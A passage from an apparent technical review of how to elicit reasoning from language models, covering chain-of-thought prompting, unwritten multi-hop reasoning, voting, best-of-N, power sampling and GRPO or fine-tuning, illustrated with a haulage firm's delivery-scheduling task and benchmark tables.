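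Much of the benefit of worked examples evidently came from getting the models to write steps at all, rather than from teaching them how to solve the problems. A bare instruction also helped, though it contains no method, and Li and colleagues point to experiments in which even examples with incorrect steps helped.

### What these prompts do for newer models

Many models now write out their steps unprompted, so these techniques add less. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, which specializes in mathematical reasoning, and two general-purpose models on GSM8K. They tested each model with the problem alone, with its answer made to begin with "Let's think step by step", and with one to sixteen worked examples in the prompt. The last two columns of the table give the best score from any number of examples.

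| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Examples from the dataset | Examples the model wrote itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Mathstral scored almost ten points lower with worked examples from the dataset. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that these examples distract a model that can already reason by making it imitate an unfamiliar style as well. The last column supports this explanation, since the loss disappears when the examples are the model's own correct solutions. The evidence from Qwen is weaker than the paper implies. The paper's text gives 83.4% as Qwen's highest score with dataset examples, but its results include the 87.6% in the table, which is only a point below the score for the bare problem.

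Llama still needed to be prompted to reason before answering. On a problem about mixing two fruit drinks, it first answered 16 litres, then calculated the correct answer, 15, and then went back to 16. An instruction to reason first makes this kind of error less likely, because the model has no earlier answer to go back to.

These are small models from 2024, and none is a reasoning model of the kind that OpenAI and DeepSeek introduced. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly found that worked examples no longer improved the mathematical reasoning of the stronger models of its time and mainly brought their answers into the expected format. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites tests on tasks from cognitive psychology in which chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered the performance of reasoning models and lowered that of other models by less.

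OpenAI's advice has changed accordingly. It told users of its o-series reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step" because those models already reason that way, according to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends short prompts that describe the desired outcome over long ones that prescribe a process, except for tasks where the exact path matters. This guidance carries less weight than a controlled trial because it comes from a developer writing about its own products, but it agrees with the trials. Under this advice, the haulage firm would state the time windows, the load limits and what makes a schedule valid, then leave the method to the model.

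### How far models get without writing anything

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by making a model answer immediately. Brauer, Verdun and Marks did this in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) with DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. Some questions asked for one recalled fact plus a number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Others asked for the sum of two recalled facts, the last letter of an Indian state capital's name, or the solution to a short chain of equations. They also tried putting meaningless *filler* between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from one upwards. The arrows run from accuracy without filler to accuracy with it.

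| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | – | – |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Last letter of a capital | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| Chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

A filler token such as a dot carries no result back to the lowest layer, so it can't extend the chain of serial operations, but it does give the network more positions to work in at the same time. Brauer and colleagues found intermediate values in the hidden states at the filler positions, in a pattern that resembled an ordinary single pass spread over more positions. When they copied those hidden states from one question to another, the second question's answer often changed. When DeepSeek V3 added two numerical facts incorrectly, both facts were usually detectable in its hidden states, but their sum was not.

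The same difficulty arises with questions that chain facts together. In a *two-hop* question, the answer to one lookup determines the next, as when a model must name the last letter of a capital city. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines questions of two, three and four hops, including failures where the model knew every fact involved. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a model retrieved the intermediate fact but its later layers often did not use it. Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Biran and colleagues copied a late layer's hidden state back into an early layer and corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. This gave the early layers a result they would otherwise have received only through a written token.

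A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model made both hops. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might say the United States because her name often appears near that country's. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided the problem by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. This is good evidence of unwritten reasoning, though of a limited kind.

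Small models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test that gives the birth years of three people, states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks when one of the other three was born. No model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

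Cutting a reasoning model off partway through its chain of thought shows how much of the chain it needs to answer correctly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. On school mathematics in English and several other widely used languages, the largest model was right about 20% of the time with no reasoning steps. Averaged over all the cut-off points, its accuracy in English was 75% on the school problems and 18% on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

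Liu and colleagues treat it as a sign of unwritten reasoning when a model answers correctly before the answer appears in the text. This probably overestimates how much reasoning is unwritten, since the text may already contain most of the working. Only the test with no written steps isolates what the model does unaided, and some correct answers on that test may come from memory.

Models seem to be getting better at reasoning without writing it down. According to Brauer and colleagues, commercial models tested in 2023 gained nothing when dots replaced their chain of thought, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34% with 300 counting tokens. Kimi K2.5 also beat K2 on both tasks they shared, although the test conditions differed somewhat. The improvement is uneven, since filler helped a large Qwen 3 model with letters but not with addition. Even the better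 scores would be far too low for a task like scheduling.

### Sensitivity to wording and format

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can produce very different scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that in one test Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and about 45 points higher with its best. A study of 20 models on 39 tasks found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest. Formatting alone can change scores by up to 40%, according to research cited in *Promptception* (2025).

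Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain how this can happen by treating the model as a mathematical function of its prompt. If x and x′ are the numerical representations of two prompts, and y is a possible next token, then to a first approximation

|log p(y|x′) − log p(y|x)| ≤ ‖gradient at x‖ × ‖x′ − x‖

The gradient measures how steeply the token's log-probability changes around the first prompt, and the last factor is the distance between the two prompts. Prompts with the same meaning can be far apart numerically, and even a short distance can change the log-probability significantly where the gradient is large. Liu and Chu also found that the template around a question typically moved the logits more than the question did. If two tokens start with equal logits, raising one by 1 takes its probability from 50% to 73%.

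Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from faulty scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including members of the GPT and Gemini families, with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks. Much of the variation came from rigid scoring that rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, and the models were more robust than earlier work had suggested.

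Pushkin and colleagues found an extreme case. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer after a particular marker, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number. With sixteen examples, the program's score rose to 81.1%, while the score from restated answers fell slightly to 84.5%. The added examples had mostly taught Qwen to use the marker, but anyone using only the program would have concluded that they had taught it to reason.

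Better scoring doesn't remove the problem entirely. In Pushkin and colleagues' trial, one added sentence raised Llama's score by 14 points even though the researchers asked for the final answer separately.

### Choosing a prompt

The haulage firm should first read a few rejected schedules. If the verifier rejected any of them only because it couldn't parse the format, the firm should fix that before comparing prompts.

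The firm can then write perhaps eight versions of the request. One should state only the constraints and the desired output. Others might ask the model to work through the route before giving the schedule, ask it to put an arrival time beside each stop, or include a solved example from another day. None should supply any part of the schedule it asks for.

Because a model's output varies from one run to the next, OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* calls writing prompts a mix of art and science. This variation also makes it easy to choose a prompt that scored best only by luck. Suppose all eight versions have a true success rate of 12.5%, and the firm tries each one 16 times. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one version produces four or more valid schedules, which looks like a doubling of the success rate. The firm should therefore choose a version using one set of delivery days,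 then compare it with the original request on a *held-out* set of days that were not used to choose it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 12.5% to 25%, the firm needs about 150 attempts with each prompt, preferably spread over many different days.

The results also help to distinguish a bad prompt from a missing ability. If success rates differ widely between versions with the same meaning, and the difference persists on the held-out days, the weaker prompts are at fault. The prompt is also at fault if the model states a wrong answer and then gets the working right, or if its score jumps when the firm changes only how it reads the answer. But if every version produces schedules that miss their time windows, and the model also miscalculates arrival times when asked for them one at a time, more rewording is unlikely to help.

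## Sampling, voting and search at answer time

If rewording the request doesn't help enough, the haulage firm can use more computation on each day's schedule without changing the model's parameters. It can collect many answers and choose one, change how the sampler draws an answer, or make the model reason for longer.

### Voting

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting for chains of thought in 2022, under the name *self-consistency*. A program samples several chains of thought at a temperature above zero, reads the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. This works when correct derivations lead to the same answer and mistaken ones lead to many different answers.

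The correct answer can win with less than half of the votes. If a model gives it 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, the correct answer will almost always win given enough votes. But voting amplifies a common mistake just as effectively. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time reaches 73% accuracy with nine votes and 85% with 25. A model that is right 40% of the time falls to 27% with nine votes and 15% with 25.

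Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, compared a single answer with a vote over eight, using three recent models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. On olympiad-style mathematics, voting raised the scores from 21% to 34%, from 59% to 65% and from 44% to 50%. On university physics, it raised them by 3 to 7 points. These gains are useful but require eight times as much generation.

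Voting needs answers that a program can compare. Two valid delivery schedules may visit the stops in different orders, so each would get one vote. Code has the same problem, and Yang and colleagues addressed it with ModeX, which measures how similar the complete responses are and returns one from the dominant group. ModeX gained 2 to 7 points over a single attempt. It would probably work badly for the firm, because 14 of its 16 schedules were invalid and the most typical schedule is likely to be one of those.

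### Best-of-N with a verifier

The firm has a verifier, so its schedules don't need to agree with one another. In *best-of-N*, the model makes N attempts and a judge picks one. If the judge accepts every valid answer and rejects every invalid one, the success rate equals pass@N, the probability that at least one of the N attempts is valid. For the firm, the estimate of pass@8 was about 77%.

The firm can also stop as soon as the verifier accepts a schedule. With a true success rate of 12.5% per attempt and a limit of eight attempts, it would make a little over five on average.

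Those figures describe one day's deliveries, but the model's success rate can vary from day to day. Suppose the model succeeds in 25% of attempts on half of the days and never succeeds on the others. Average pass@1 is still 12.5%, but eight attempts now produce a valid schedule on only 45% of days, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%.

A faulty verifier sets another limit. Suppose the firm forgot to program a rule about drivers' breaks, and the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of the invalid schedules. The share of accepted schedules that are really valid is then

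0.125 / (0.125 + 0.875 × 0.05) ≈ 74%

With more attempts, the firm is more likely to get an accepted schedule, but about a quarter of the accepted schedules will still be invalid. Picking the answer a judge scores highest can give worse results as N grows, because the top score among a thousand answers is more likely to come from a judging error than the top score among eight.

A verifier that can check unfinished schedules also lets the software abandon bad ones early, which is the idea behind search methods for planning.

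### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a method that needs neither a verifier nor comparable answers. *Power sampling* draws a complete answer y with probability

P(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, the sum runs over all possible answers, and α is greater than 1. At α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

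This resembles sampling at a temperature of 0.25, which also raises probabilities to the fourth power. The difference is that a low temperature does so one token at a time, without regard to what can follow. Suppose an answer can begin with opening A, which has a probability of 0.6, or opening B, which has 0.4. Opening A has six equally likely completions, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 0.1. Opening B has only one completion. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability of starting with A is

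0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) ≈ 84%

Power sampling at α = 4 starts with B with a probability of

0.4⁴ / (6 × 0.1⁴ + 0.4⁴) ≈ 98%

Power sampling is much better than voting if the six completions of A are six different mistakes and B leads to the right answer, but it misses an answer that voting would have found if the six are the same correct solution written in different ways.

No program can add up p(y′)^α over every possible answer. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a kind of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which reaches the desired distribution through a long series of small random changes. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature. The program picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there to the end of the block. It then replaces the old version with the new one with probability

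min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)])

q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version. The troublesome sum cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator. After ten rewrites, the model writes the next block. For an average answer of 679 tokens, the procedure generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table shows some of their results on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems). The last row shows the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

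| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 50.8% | 73.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 40.6% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics with Qwen and beat it on programming, even though it involves no training. However, most of its improvement over ordinary sampling comes from lowering the temperature, which accounts for 19 of Qwen's 25 points on MATH500 and requires no extra computation. The 60-point lead over the trained Phi model on HumanEval is also misleading, because training had made that model worse at programming.

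### Faster samplers, and what they sample

The Markov chain is slow because each rewrite has to finish before the next one starts. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) replaces the chain with 64 candidate answers that the model extends in parallel at a temperature of 1/α. Each candidate has a weight, which shrinks most where the model is unsure of its next token. When a few candidates hold most of the total weight, the program copies them and drops those with low weights. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this method scored 71.5%, compared with 70.6% for the Markov chain. It took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while the chain took 28 times as long.

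Power-SMC's speed advantage depends on the system it runs on. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, wrote their own version of Power-SMC and compared it with competing methods on vLLM, software that serves language models efficiently. It took about as long as the Markov chain. A likely explanation is that running 64 candidates in parallel adds little time on a processor that would otherwise be partly idle, but much more on a busy one.

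Zhou and colleagues kept the Markov chain but changed where it rewrites. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so the rewrite changes details but not the overall approach. Their sampler favours positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. To test this idea, they restarted solutions 16 times from each of several positions. The share of distinct final answers was 63% at positions with the largest jumps and 47% at those with the smallest. On MATH500, the change raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 67.4% to 71.9%.

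Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also use uncertainty to save time. Their sampler skips the rewrites for any block in which the model was confident throughout. It ran up to 12.6 times faster than the Markov chain on the same software, and its accuracy was best or tied for best in five of nine settings. It omits a correction that exact sampling requires, but they found that this made little difference.

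Accuracy figures from different groups are hard to compare because their baselines differ. For Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, ordinary sampling scored 21% in Karan and Du's tests, 41% in Zhou and colleagues' and 52% in Azizi and colleagues', so the gain from the original Markov chain also varied, at 52, 24 and 11 points respectively. The differences presumably come from the prompts and from how each group extracted the code from the model's answer.

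Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether these samplers draw from the power distribution at all. In a run of Power-SMC with 64 candidates, the final answers had only six distinct beginnings, and changing α hardly affected how likely the answers were. They therefore tried a cruder procedure, which writes 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most likely. On MATH500 it scored 70.0%, 76.9% and 45.6% on three models, against 70.6%, 76.9% and 46.6% for Power-SMC. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 1.5 to 3 points lower than Power-SMC. Writing complete answers and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token scored within a point of Power-SMC on GPQA.

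They then trained models to imitate the power distribution directly, which avoids the unreliable samplers. If the distribution caused the gains, matching it more closely should have increased them. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this training achieved the best scores of any method, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. But on Phi-3.5-mini it scored 3 points below Power-SMC on MATH500, and the Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into very short answers.

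The collapse follows from the formula because each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.7 per token has a total probability of 2.8%, while a careful hundred-token answer at 0.9 per token has 0.003%. Raising both to the fourth power increases the ratio between them from about a thousand to about a trillion. Practical samplers avoid the collapse only because they don't reach the distribution they aim for.

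High probability is also an imperfect guide to correctness. Zhou and colleagues compared their sampler with best-of-N, which used the same number of tokens and chose the answer with the highest average log-probability. With Qwen3-8B-Base sampling at a low temperature, best-of-N scored 74.4% on MATH500, while a single low-temperature answer scored 77.6%. Their sampler beat best-of-N in most comparisons, so the rewriting helps. However, its gains over low-temperature sampling on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME were not statistically significant.

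Combining power sampling with voting can be worse than using either alone. Yang and colleagues took the same eight answers they had used for plain voting and weighted each vote as power sampling would at α = 4. An answer twenty times as likely as another then gets 8,000 times the weight, so the most likely answer usually decides the vote alone. Scores fell in seven of nine settings. In the worst, Nemotron's mathematics score dropped from 34% to 16%, below its score for a single answer. In one setting, the weighting increased the average share of votes for correct answers from 43% to 46%, but the leading wrong answer gained even more. Limiting how much weight any answer could gain removed the large losses, though the best improvement over plain voting was only 1.5 points.

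For the haulage firm, the most important result may be that power sampling adds little to a post-trained model. In Talwar and colleagues' tests on MATH500, Power-SMC raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model from 39.0% to 70.6%, but the post-trained version only from 73.1% to 76.9%. Low temperature alone brought the post-trained version to 75.4%. Power-SMC also needs token probabilities and the ability to restart an answer partway through, which a chat service may not provide. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) moves the extra computation from answering to training by teaching a model to produce the sharpened answers in one attempt. It reports gains of up to 23 points on MATH500 when weaker starting models are included, and 4.4 points for a model that had already had reinforcement learning with verified rewards.

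### Thinking for longer

A model can also spend more computation on a single chain of thought. Each token adds serial steps, so with a longer chain the model can do a longer calculation, check it, and try again if the check fails. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it reported that accuracy on competition mathematics kept rising as the model spent more time reasoning.

In their 2025 s1 project, Muennighoff and colleagues found a simple way to control the length of a model's reasoning. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions. Whenever the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaced it with the word "Wait", and the model carried on, often by rechecking its work. This *budget forcing* raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The software can also cap the length by inserting the end marker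 early.

Longer reasoning does not always help. Researchers use *overthinking* for reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful, and *inverse scaling* for accuracy that falls as reasoning gets longer. To detect either, they have to vary the length of reasoning on the same problems, because models tend to write more about hard problems. Long answers can therefore be wrong more often even if the length does no harm.

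Gema and colleagues ran such a test in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as the models reasoned for longer, so the researchers built tasks to provoke a decline, including easy counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers and logic puzzles with many interlocking constraints. They counted a change as a trend only if accuracy moved by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on several of these tasks. Because the researchers designed the tasks to lower accuracy, the results show that the failure exists but are little evidence of how common it is in ordinary use. The puzzles resemble a delivery schedule more closely than arithmetic does, so the firm has reason to test before buying a larger budget.

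*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) later found a similar problem in models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer, and accuracy was still erratic after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning eliminated the collapse, and accuracy then peaked at 77.1% with chains of only about 35 to 40 tokens. These results suggest that the harm depends on how a model learned to reason, though they come from a very different range of lengths.

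Sharpening can also interfere with long reasoning. Azizi and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to 0.25 reduced Qwen3-4B's score on HumanEval from 46.8% to 40.8%. They attribute the drop to the model ending its reasoning too soon, which their sampler avoids by raising α gradually over the first 100 tokens.

The firm could test the same delivery days with several reasoning budgets and record the share of valid schedules at each. A fair test would compare each budget with separate attempts that use the same total number of tokens. If each attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time and a reliable verifier checks the results, eight independent attempts produce at least one valid schedule about 66% of the time, so a single chain eight times as long would have to succeed that often to match them.

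### Comparing the methods

The costs below are relative to one ordinary answer.

| Method | Verifier needed? | Cost | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | No, but the answers must be comparable | N answers | The most common answer is wrong |
| Best-of-N with a verifier | Yes | Up to N answers | Every attempt fails, or the verifier accepts a bad one |
| Best-of-N by the model's own probability | No | N answers | The likeliest answer is wrong |
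| Power sampling by Markov chain | No | About 9 times the tokens; 10 to 43 times the waiting time in Azizi and colleagues' tests | One likely wrong answer outweighs many less likely correct ones |
| Power-SMC | No | 64 parallel candidates; 0.8 to 3.3 times the waiting time in the same tests | The candidates become near-copies of each other |
| Longer thinking | No | Grows with the length of the reasoning | The model gets distracted or abandons a correct answer |

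The firm's verifier uses little compute and checks every constraint, so best-of-N is the obvious first choice. If the true success rate is 12.5% per attempt, a limit of 16 attempts would raise the chance of finding a valid schedule to about 88%, and a limit of 32 would raise it to almost 99%. The firm would have to pay for these attempts every morning, and they would help very little on days when the model almost never finds a valid schedule.

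## Training that brings reasoning out

With best-of-N sampling, the haulage firm pays for up to 32 attempts every morning. Training could make the model more likely to produce a valid schedule on its first attempt. The two main kinds of training are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model learns from its own attempts, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers.

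### One round of reinforcement learning

Most RLVR for reasoning uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative that uses fewer computing resources than an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward. With GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the average reward of those attempts replaces the prediction.

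The model first makes a group of attempts at each question, using a temperature high enough for the attempts to differ. The training runs in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16 attempts per question, so the haulage firm's sixteen schedules would make one group. A verifier then gives each attempt a reward, r, of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. DeepSeek also rewarded answers in the requested format.

Next, the algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

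A(i) = [r(i) − mean of the group's rewards] / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With 2 valid schedules in 16, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. Each valid schedule gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 = +2.65 and each invalid one gets −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38, so the two positive advantages together equal the fourteen negative ones in magnitude.

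In the last step, an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of attempts with positive advantages more likely and those of the others less likely. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, the procedure maximises the average of

min[ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, the procedure gains nothing by making a token from a valid schedule more than 20% likelier, so one lucky group can't change the model too much. DeepSeek's version also subtracts a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration.

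The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, this way for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any worked solutions to imitate. Its answers also grew longer and included more rechecking, although DeepSeek did not directly reward either.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even if it had nothing to do with the result. Adding up the advantages across attempts corrects for this. Suppose eight of the firm's sixteen attempts, including the two that produce valid schedules, start with the stop that has the tightest time window, and the other eight start with the nearest stop. The advantages for the tight-window opening total 2 × 2.65 − 6 × 0.38, or about +3.0, and those for the nearest-stop opening total about −3.0. A remark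 that appears in all sixteen attempts gets a total of zero.

If all sixteen schedules fail or all sixteen succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. About 12% of groups contain no success when the true success rate is 12.5%, but about 85% contain none when it is 1%. If the firm's model never succeeds on half of the delivery days, half of its training groups will be useless. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt, though generating the discarded attempts still costs money.

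### Learning from rewards and learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training. Training on a worked schedule raises the probability of every token in it, including the arrival times and the punctuation. The examples may come from people, from a stronger model (*distillation*), or from the model's own accepted attempts.

Training on the model's own accepted attempts is close to RLVR but ignores the failures. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues measured how much learning from failures adds in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026). They had a small Qwen model make 20 attempts at each of 50 problems it sometimes solved, then trained it on the tokens where it had been most uncertain. Learning from correct attempts alone raised its MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%. When the training also made the choices in incorrect attempts less likely, the score reached 50.2%.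 The firm's fourteen rejected schedules may therefore be worth keeping.

Rewards contain very little information. Each verdict provides at most one bit, and because most of the firm's attempts fail, its sixteen verdicts provide only about 8.7 bits. A demonstration contains far more information but doesn't mark which details matter, so the model has to learn them all. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, suggest that reinforcement learning can therefore succeed with a much smaller change to the model than training on demonstrations requires.

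### How small the change can be

Morris and colleagues tested this by limiting how many numbers training could adjust. An ordinary low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds a product of two narrow matrices to each of a network's large ones, which usually means training millions of parameters. Their version, TinyLoRA, builds every added matrix from fixed parts and trains only a few numbers, shared across the added matrices, that control how the parts are combined. Thirteen of these numbers take up 26 bytes, but they change weights throughout the network.

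With 13 trained parameters, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached 83% and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but its detailed results list 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for a smaller one with 3 billion parameters. If 88.2% is right, training 13 parameters added only about three points. The evidence from harder tests is better. The table's average covers GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and three other mathematics tests. The first and last rows come from another group's work, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little.

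| Parameters trained with GRPO | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training just 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion, and training 196 achieved 87%. So few numbers seem unlikely to hold a method for solving competition problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training only had to change its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. The model had also already been post-trained, which may have left less for this training to change.

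A few examples can be enough for supervised fine-tuning too, if the model is large. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved only slightly or got worse. An adapter with 0.03% as many trainable parameters also produced large gains at 32 billion, so the larger model's advantage was not simply that it had more parameters to store what it learned. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, cite similar work in which such an adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance.

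The small models' loss on held-out examples improved. They got better at predicting R1's style of writing without getting better at solving problems. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on demonstrations should therefore measure its success rate as well as its loss.

Small models can also fail to learn from rewards when the adapter is too small. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti ran RLVR on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for less than a day on one processor, and low-rank adapters consistently failed. These adapters were far larger than the thirteen parameters Morris and colleagues trained. The results agree with Morris and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer trained parameters, though the short training time may also have contributed to the failures.

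Akgül and colleagues compressed a change that reinforcement learning (RL) had already made. For each of four RL-trained models, they trained an adapter on its base model to imitate the trained version's token probabilities on 100 randomly chosen problems. The adapters had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the models, yet with them the base models matched the trained versions on MATH-500 and GSM8K. The improvement evidently fits in few parameters once it has been found. The experiment doesn't show how little training would be needed to find it, because the adapters learned from models that had already had the full training.

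They therefore also tried replacing full reinforcement learning with their method of training on uncertain tokens. It cost $4 to $25 per model, compared with their estimates of $600 for a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model and $103,000 for a longer run on a 32-billion-parameter model. They report that it matched or beat full reinforcement learning, but some of the scores they compared it with look low. They measured 64.6% on MATH-500 for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the model from the $103,000 run, while Venhoff and colleagues measured 95.8%. The two groups' scores for the base model were much closer, at 54.8% and 61.1%. The cheaper method scored 63.6%, so it may have produced only a fraction of the expensive run's gain.

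### One token in twenty-five

If a few numbers can produce most of the gain, the trained model may make different choices at only a few points in an answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for those points in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base directly with GRPO, without demonstrations, after removing training problems that also appeared in AIME 2022 or 2023. They then ran both models 16 times on each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The base model was right in 10.0% of attempts and the trained model in 19.3%.

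They then tried to close this gap by changing how the base model wrote its answers, and recorded the share of the gain that each change recovered:

recovery = [pass@1 with the change − pass@1 of the base model] / [pass@1 of the trained model − pass@1 of the base model]

Their most successful method ran both models at every step and compared their most likely next tokens. If the tokens matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If they differed, the program used the trained model's token. They differed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's token there raised pass@1 to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain.

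| Method on the 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| First word forced to be "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, plus the base model's own likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The borrowed tokens influenced the other 96% of the answer, because the base model continued from text that included them. Answers grew from about 3,250 tokens on average to 6,200, almost as long as the trained model's. Where the models agreed, they also had the same most likely token, so the base model usually wrote what the trained model would have written. Borrowing the tokens on which they disagreed was therefore likely to recover much of the gain. The more informative finding is that the models disagreed on only about 4% of tokens.

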